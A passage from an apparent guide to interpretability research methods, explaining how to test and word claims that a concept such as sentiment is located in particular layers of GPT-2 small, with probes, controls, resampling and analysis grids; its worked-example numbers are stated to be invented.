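| One layer's dictionary or all 12 as the denominator | Prevalence of single-token features in GPT-2 small | 1.48% or 0.12% |
| Gemma Scope or BatchTopK | Layer with the most single-token features in Gemma-2-2B | Layer 2 or layer 6 |
| Gemma Scope or BatchTopK | Single-token features in the last third of Gemma-3-1B | 31% or 48% |
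| 25 or 100 active entries | Average effect of a deletion at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B | −0.152 or −0.036 |
| Random seed of the SAE | The 50 most important features in GPT-2 | About 47 have no match |
| Small penalty on total strength | Share of those 50 that recur | 6.4% to 94.9% |

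## How to verify a claim about layers

A typical claim about layers is that sentiment is located in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, and published results disagree about it. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, predicted that the model combines sentiment words with their context in its middle layers. The test patched activations between 8,000 pairs of sentences that differed in features such as negation and sarcasm. No type of context had its strongest effect in the middle third of the layers; roughly half peaked in the last layer and the rest in the first three. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that sentiment directions learned from simple templates transferred best to real film reviews near the middle of the model.

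The two papers measured different effects on different texts, so neither refutes the other. The steps below show how to test the claim or judge someone else's test of it. The results in the worked example are invented, but any result with a named source is real.

### From a sentence to a test

To test a claim that a concept is located in the middle layers, a reader first needs to define "located" as decodable, written or used, and "middle" as a list of layers. The example starts with decodable, which is the easiest to test. If the blocks of GPT-2 small are numbered from 1 to 12, the middle third is blocks 5 to 8. Hatua's prediction covers five layers where the paper first states it and four where it reports the result. If the concept were equally decodable from every layer, noise alone would put the peak in a four-layer middle 33% of the time and in a five-layer middle 42%.

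A claim that a layer represents sentiment needs a test of abstractness, because a probe can often guess the sentiment of a review from single words like "awful". One solution is to test the probe on four types of sentence in equal numbers: "the film was exciting", "not exciting", "boring" and "not boring". Each word then occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences. A classifier that adds up one score per word can get at most three of the four types right, or 75%, so a probe with 85% accuracy must be using combinations of words.

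Acharya, Rimal and colleagues used a similar design in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) to probe 16 models for facts about how words are spelled. They compared each probe with the best predictor that used only simple properties of the word, such as its length. On the counting tasks, the probes beat this baseline only after the researchers rebuilt the examples so that these properties no longer predicted the answer.

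Results also depend on the token position. Acharya and colleagues found that about 70% of the above-floor information about letters at a word's own tokens was already in the starting embedding. At the end of a question about the word, a further signal appeared more than halfway through the layers, and it was stronger in larger models. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues (2023) found that models collect information at commas and at nouns such as "movie". Removing the sentiment direction everywhere reduced above-chance accuracy on a review task by 76%, compared with 36% when it was removed only at commas.

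### What to write down before the first run

A plan for the example could look like this:

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sense of "located" | Decodable by a linear probe |
| Abstractness | Accuracy on the four sentence types, compared with a word-score classifier |
| Hook point and position | Residual stream after each block, at the last token |
| Data | 2,000 sentences: 1,000 to train the probes, 500 to choose layers, 500 for the final test |
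| Peak rule | Highest accuracy |
| Comparison | Choose the best block in each third of the model, then compare the three on the final test |
| Supported if | The middle block beats both others, with 95% intervals above zero |
| Refuted if | An outer block beats the middle one by the same standard |
| Otherwise | Undecided |

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studied models up to Pythia-70M, argues that a numerical threshold set in advance prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. Acharya and colleagues, for example, planned to report that on one task the gap between what a probe could read and what the model answered narrowed as models got larger. They decided in advance to make this claim only if the correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.4 in magnitude. The correlation was −0.31 ($p$ = 0.24), so they dropped the claim.

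*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that plans matter more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, even though anyone can easily rerun it, because cost no longer limits how many analyses a researcher can try before reporting one. This applies well to small models, where running another probe takes seconds. The paper accepts exploration as long as researchers label it as such.

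Some tests will neither succeed nor fail. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists predictions as "unscoreable" when the instrument or the intervention failed its own checks. An attempt to delete sentiment belongs in this category if a separate probe can still detect the sentiment afterwards. The paper also reserves three random seeds for a later replication, and their results have not been examined.

### Every layer, with controls

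The researcher now runs the probe on all 12 layers and the starting embedding. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that this takes little compute, because one pass through the model records every layer. The paper reports such a scan for social bias in GPT-2 small and BERT-base. On its easier data, probes were nearly perfect at every depth, so which layer scored best meant almost nothing. On harder data, the best layer was 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, and it was never the last. A study that started at layer 5 would have missed most of these peaks.

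The controls should include shuffled labels and copies of the model with random weights, both tested at every layer so that the full curves can be compared. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) shows why, although its models process recordings of brain activity rather than text. In the case where an intermediate layer beat the output by the largest margin (0.202), the random copy's curve followed the trained model's, so the peak came from the architecture.

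Claims about parts of a layer need a reference that accounts for depth. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-examined a method that had found bias-related attention heads mainly in late layers. The paper compared these heads with others in the same layers, using two models and several versions of the reference and the labels. In seven of the eight combinations, the heads were in earlier layers than expected by chance, and in none were they concentrated in late layers.

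### The price of picking the best layer

Suppose a probe is right on 85% of 500 test sentences. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. If all 12 layers have a true accuracy of 85% and their errors are independent, each measured score is 85 plus random noise, and the researcher picks the highest. The largest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer would therefore score about $1.63 \times 1.6 \approx 2.6$ points above its true value, or 87.6%.

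In practice the errors are far from independent. All layers see the same 500 sentences, and a confusing sentence tends to mislead the probes on most of them. If every pair of layers has an error correlation of $\rho$, the expected excess is

$$1.63 \times 1.6 \times \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.73, it is about 1.3 points. The shared part of the error moves the whole curve up or down, so it does not change which layer scores highest.

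The excess also varies in real studies. Acharya and colleagues probed 12 layers with 800 examples per task. Taking the highest score, rather than the score of a layer selected on other data, added 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, choosing the layer on the test data raised the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer beat the output only because of this choice.

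To avoid overestimating accuracy, the plan chooses the layer on one set of 500 sentences and measures its accuracy on another. If block 7 scores 87% on the first set and 85% on the second, the figure to report is 85%. This is an unbiased estimate of block 7's accuracy, but it doesn't confirm that block 7 is the best layer. That requires comparing all the layers' scores on the second set.

For that, the comparison should be paired. Suppose block 7 is right on 425 of the 500 new sentences and block 9, the best late block, on 420. Only block 7 is right on 20 sentences, and only block 9 on 15. The other 465 sentences do not distinguish the two blocks. The difference is 1 point, with a standard error of

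$$\frac{\sqrt{(20 + 15) - (20 - 15)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would have given 2.3 points. Even with the smaller error, the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 3.3, so the claim is undecided under the plan. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 1,400 test sentences.

Resampling extends this to the whole curve. The researcher draws 500 sentences at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and keeps each sentence's results for all 12 layers together. The peak rule then picks a layer from the new curve. After 1,000 repetitions, the peaks might be distributed like this:

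| Block | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resamples in which it is highest | 18% | 46% | 17% | 15% | 4% |

Blocks 6 to 9 contain 96% of the peaks, so that range describes the result better than "block 7". The researcher should draw the four versions of a sentence together, because they are not independent. This procedure covers only the noise from the test sentences. To include the noise from training, the researcher also has to resample the training sentences and refit the probes.

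These checks do not protect against unsuitable data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) selected layers for two existing lie-detection probes in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. The selected layers were 4 and 5 under a general validation procedure, but 22 and 36 when role-play data was used. Resampling either set of texts could not have revealed a shift this large, because that requires a second dataset from a different source.

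### A random direction at the same depth

The next step tests whether the model uses sentiment at the chosen depth. The researcher deletes the sentiment direction after one block at a time and measures how far the model's preference for "great" over "terrible" falls when it completes "This movie is". The researcher then repeats the test with random directions at the same block. Each random change to the vector should be as large as the real one, since simply deleting a random direction usually changes the activation very little.

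| Fall in the preference for the right word | Block 3 | Block 7 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| Random directions, average | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| Difference | 10 points | 21 points | 9 points |

The raw effect is largest at block 3, but random changes there produce most of it too, because they have more later blocks to disrupt. The difference between the raw effect and the effect of random changes is largest at block 7. One random direction per block is not enough. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* used ten random sets of heads matched by layer. By the same rule as for random networks, ten draws cannot give a $p$-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, so it is worth using at least 20.

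A random control can also be too easy to beat. In the 2023 paper on sentiment directions, patching Pythia-1.4B along the best direction flipped 53.5% of predictions on real reviews, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. This is strong evidence that the direction matters, but the paper reports the best layer for each method, so these figures don't measure how the effect varies with depth.

The choice of output can also create a depth profile. Hatua measured the effect of each patch with a probe on GPT-2's final layer. If the patches replaced the whole residual stream at the position the probe reads, the probe would read the other sentence's activation after a patch in the last layer, and the effect would be as large as possible. Similarly, if two sentences differ in one word, replacing the stream at that word before the first block makes the rest of the run identical to the other sentence's.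 The effect could therefore peak at both ends whatever the model does in between. The model's next-word predictions are a better output to measure, although a patch of the whole stream at the last position still has its full effect in the last layer.

An intervention also needs its own data. Canby and colleagues used 40% of their sentences to train the probes behind the intervention, another 40% for the probes that checked it, and 20% for testing. The plan's 2,000 sentences would be too few for all of this.

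### Twenty-four analyses of one claim

Two competent researchers could follow these steps and still make different choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter when searching for the circuit, meaning the components and connections, that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John. The study ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The dominant layers were early in 47.9% of these circuits, late in 43.6% and in the middle in 8.5%.

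Some of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, two analyses still identified different parts of the network 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method's results are therefore more consistent than chance, but the layers it identifies depend heavily on the settings. The single-author study covers one model and one task, so the percentages may not carry over to sentiment.

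The same approach works on a smaller scale. For the sentiment claim, a grid could combine two read-outs (a trained linear probe and a difference-of-means direction), three hook points (residual stream, attention output and feed-forward output), two datasets, and two peak rules (the highest score, and the first layer within one standard error of it). That makes $2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ analyses. Here are three possible outcomes:

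| Outcome | Peak in blocks 1–3 | Block 4 | Blocks 5–8 | Blocks 9–12 | Two analyses name different thirds | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 21 | 2 | 24% | "Middle" |
| B | 1 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 63% | "Not before layer 4" |
| C | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 69% | None |

The second column from the right uses Mahale's flip rate, the probability that two analyses drawn at random give different answers. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses give answer $c$, it is

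$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With 24 analyses and three possible answers, the highest possible value is 70%, so outcome C is close to complete disagreement.

Mahale accepts a claim only if a fixed share of the analyses agree on it. The most lenient threshold is 80%, which means at least 20 of the 24 analyses. In outcome A, 21 analyses support "middle", so that claim passes. In outcome B, only 11 support "middle", so it fails, but 23 put the peak at block 4 or later, so that broader claim passes. In outcome C, only 16 put the peak at block 4 or later, which is too few.

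"Not before layer 4" is a much weaker claim than "middle". It covers nine of 12 blocks, so peaks placed at random would satisfy it 75% of the time, compared with 33% for "middle". A threshold of 80% is only five percentage points above chance. The researcher should run the same grid on random-weight copies and report the share of peaks that satisfy the claim in both the trained and random-weight models.

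There also needs to be a rule for whether to count analyses that find no clear peak. If 12 of the 24 curves are flat and ten of the other 12 peak in the middle, the share that peaks in the middle is 42% with the flat curves included and 83% without them. In Mahale's grid, 52% of the analyses returned no circuit. The rate was 0.3% with one measure of success and 78% with another.

Looking at each choice separately also helps. In outcome B, all eight analyses of the residual stream might peak in the middle, while most analyses of the attention and feed-forward outputs peak later. This pattern would be meaningful because the hook points test different senses of "located". But a researcher who noticed it only after seeing the results would have to confirm it on new data, since choosing the most favourable hook point is no better than choosing the most favourable layer.

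A result of 21 out of 24 in the grid can't be converted to a $p$-value as if it were 21 heads in 24 coin tosses, because the 24 analyses were deliberately selected and share a model and much of their data. Mahale computed no $p$-values across the grid for this reason.

Repeating an analysis with new random seeds is useful but cannot replace the grid. In Mahale's study the seed determined which prompts were used, and fixing the seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.0009, while fixing the measure of success lowered it by 0.138. Finer claims are more sensitive to the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either. They recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively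 suggest requiring at least 80% overlap before calling a circuit stable. They also advise varying the strength of the intervention, because the circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise added to the input.

If the claim rests on SAE features, the grid needs at least two families of dictionaries and several seeds of each.

### Models and concepts are not independent samples

A researcher who wants to generalize from sentiment to "abstract concepts are in the middle layers of GPT-2 small" may test seven concepts and find that six peak in the middle. The seven results aren't independent, because all the concepts are tested on the same weights and probably on the same kind of generated text, and some overlap in meaning, as sentiment and moral valence do. Anything unusual about one layer can shift several peaks together.

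If the peak depths of $n$ concepts have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information about the average depth as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent concepts. With seven concepts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.75. If the depths have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 9.1 points and not the 4.5 that seven independent concepts would give. The correlation is hard to estimate from a single model, so the researcher needs either several models or a more modest claim.

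Models from the same family are not independent. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this about their 16 models, which come from seven families, and calculate uncertainty intervals by resampling whole families. Four sizes of Pythia should count as closer to one model than to four because they share their training data.

Suppose a study has peak depths for seven concepts in nine models from three families. To resample by model and concept, the researcher

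1. draws three families at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the models in each;
2. draws seven concepts in the same way;
3. takes the peak depth for every combination of a drawn model and a drawn concept, and averages them;
4. repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

A family or concept drawn twice in a resample counts twice. If one family or concept is responsible for the result, the averages will vary widely between resamples. With only three families, the interval is crude because only ten different combinations are possible, and one resample in nine consists of the same family three times. In that case, it is better to show the result for each family as well.

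The scope of a claim determines what to resample. A claim about sentiment in GPT-2 small covers one concept and one model, so only the texts need resampling. A claim about abstract concepts in GPT-2 small requires resampling concepts, and a claim about sentiment in small models requires resampling models. A study that tests several claims also has to correct for their number. Acharya and colleagues used Holm's method, which requires the smallest of four $p$-values to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on.

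### What the steps cost

For GPT-2 small, most of these steps take very little compute. The estimates below assume two datasets of 2,000 sentences, with 50 tokens per sentence and activations recorded at one position.

| Step | Runs of the model | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Record three hook points in all 12 blocks | 4,000 | About 440 MB of storage |
| Read-outs for the 24 analyses | None | 144 fits, half of them simple averages |
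| Resample the test sentences 1,000 times | None | Arithmetic on saved results |
| Shuffled labels | None | 144 fits per shuffle |
| 20 random-weight copies | 80,000 | 2,880 fits |
| Delete one real and 20 random directions after each block, 500 sentences | 126,000 | None |
| Dictionaries for 12 layers, three seeds, one hook point | Depends on the training data | 36 training runs |

Without the dictionaries, that is 210,000 runs, or 10.5 million tokens. At about two operations per parameter per token, the total is $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which takes less than five minutes on a processor that performs ten trillion per second. Real code is slower, but an afternoon should be enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some controls, such as replacing only one block's weights with random ones, need at most one extra pass through the model. Most of the compute goes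 to training dictionaries, and writing good sentences probably takes the most human time.

### Wording the claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways explanations of networks go wrong, one of which is a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. Fixing this takes more careful wording of the claim rather than better statistics.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
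|---|---|
| One probe, one dataset, highest layer is block 7 | "In this dataset, the probe scored highest after block 7" |
| Peak confirmed on new texts, with a resampled range | "Sentiment is easiest to decode after blocks 6 to 9" |
| Random-weight copies show no similar peak | "Training produced this peak" |
| Sentiment readable in the outputs of blocks 5 to 8 but not in their inputs | "Blocks 5 to 8 write sentiment to the residual stream" |
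| Deleting the direction there changes predictions more than random changes do | "Predictions depend on this direction at that depth" |
| Hiding the direction from one block changes predictions | "That block uses sentiment" |
| The grid agrees only on a lower limit | "Sentiment does not peak before layer 4" |
| The grid does not agree | "These analyses do not agree on a location" |

Each wording also has to name the model, the token position and the kind of text. The last row means only that these methods did not find a stable location for sentiment, which may still have one. If a curve has two peaks of similar height, the claim should include both. A peak in a separation curve supports only the decodable wording. Henry likewise cautions that Concept Allocation Zones are not meant to show where the computation happens.

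A reader can often do a rough check of a published claim without running any experiments. They can calculate the standard error from the accuracy and the number of test texts, then use the published curve to see which layers fall within about two standard errors of the peak. With 500 texts and a peak of 85%, that includes every layer above roughly 82%. If those layers run from block 4 to block 11, the curve alone does not support a claim that the concept is in the middle layers, and the reader would need the paired results to narrow the range.
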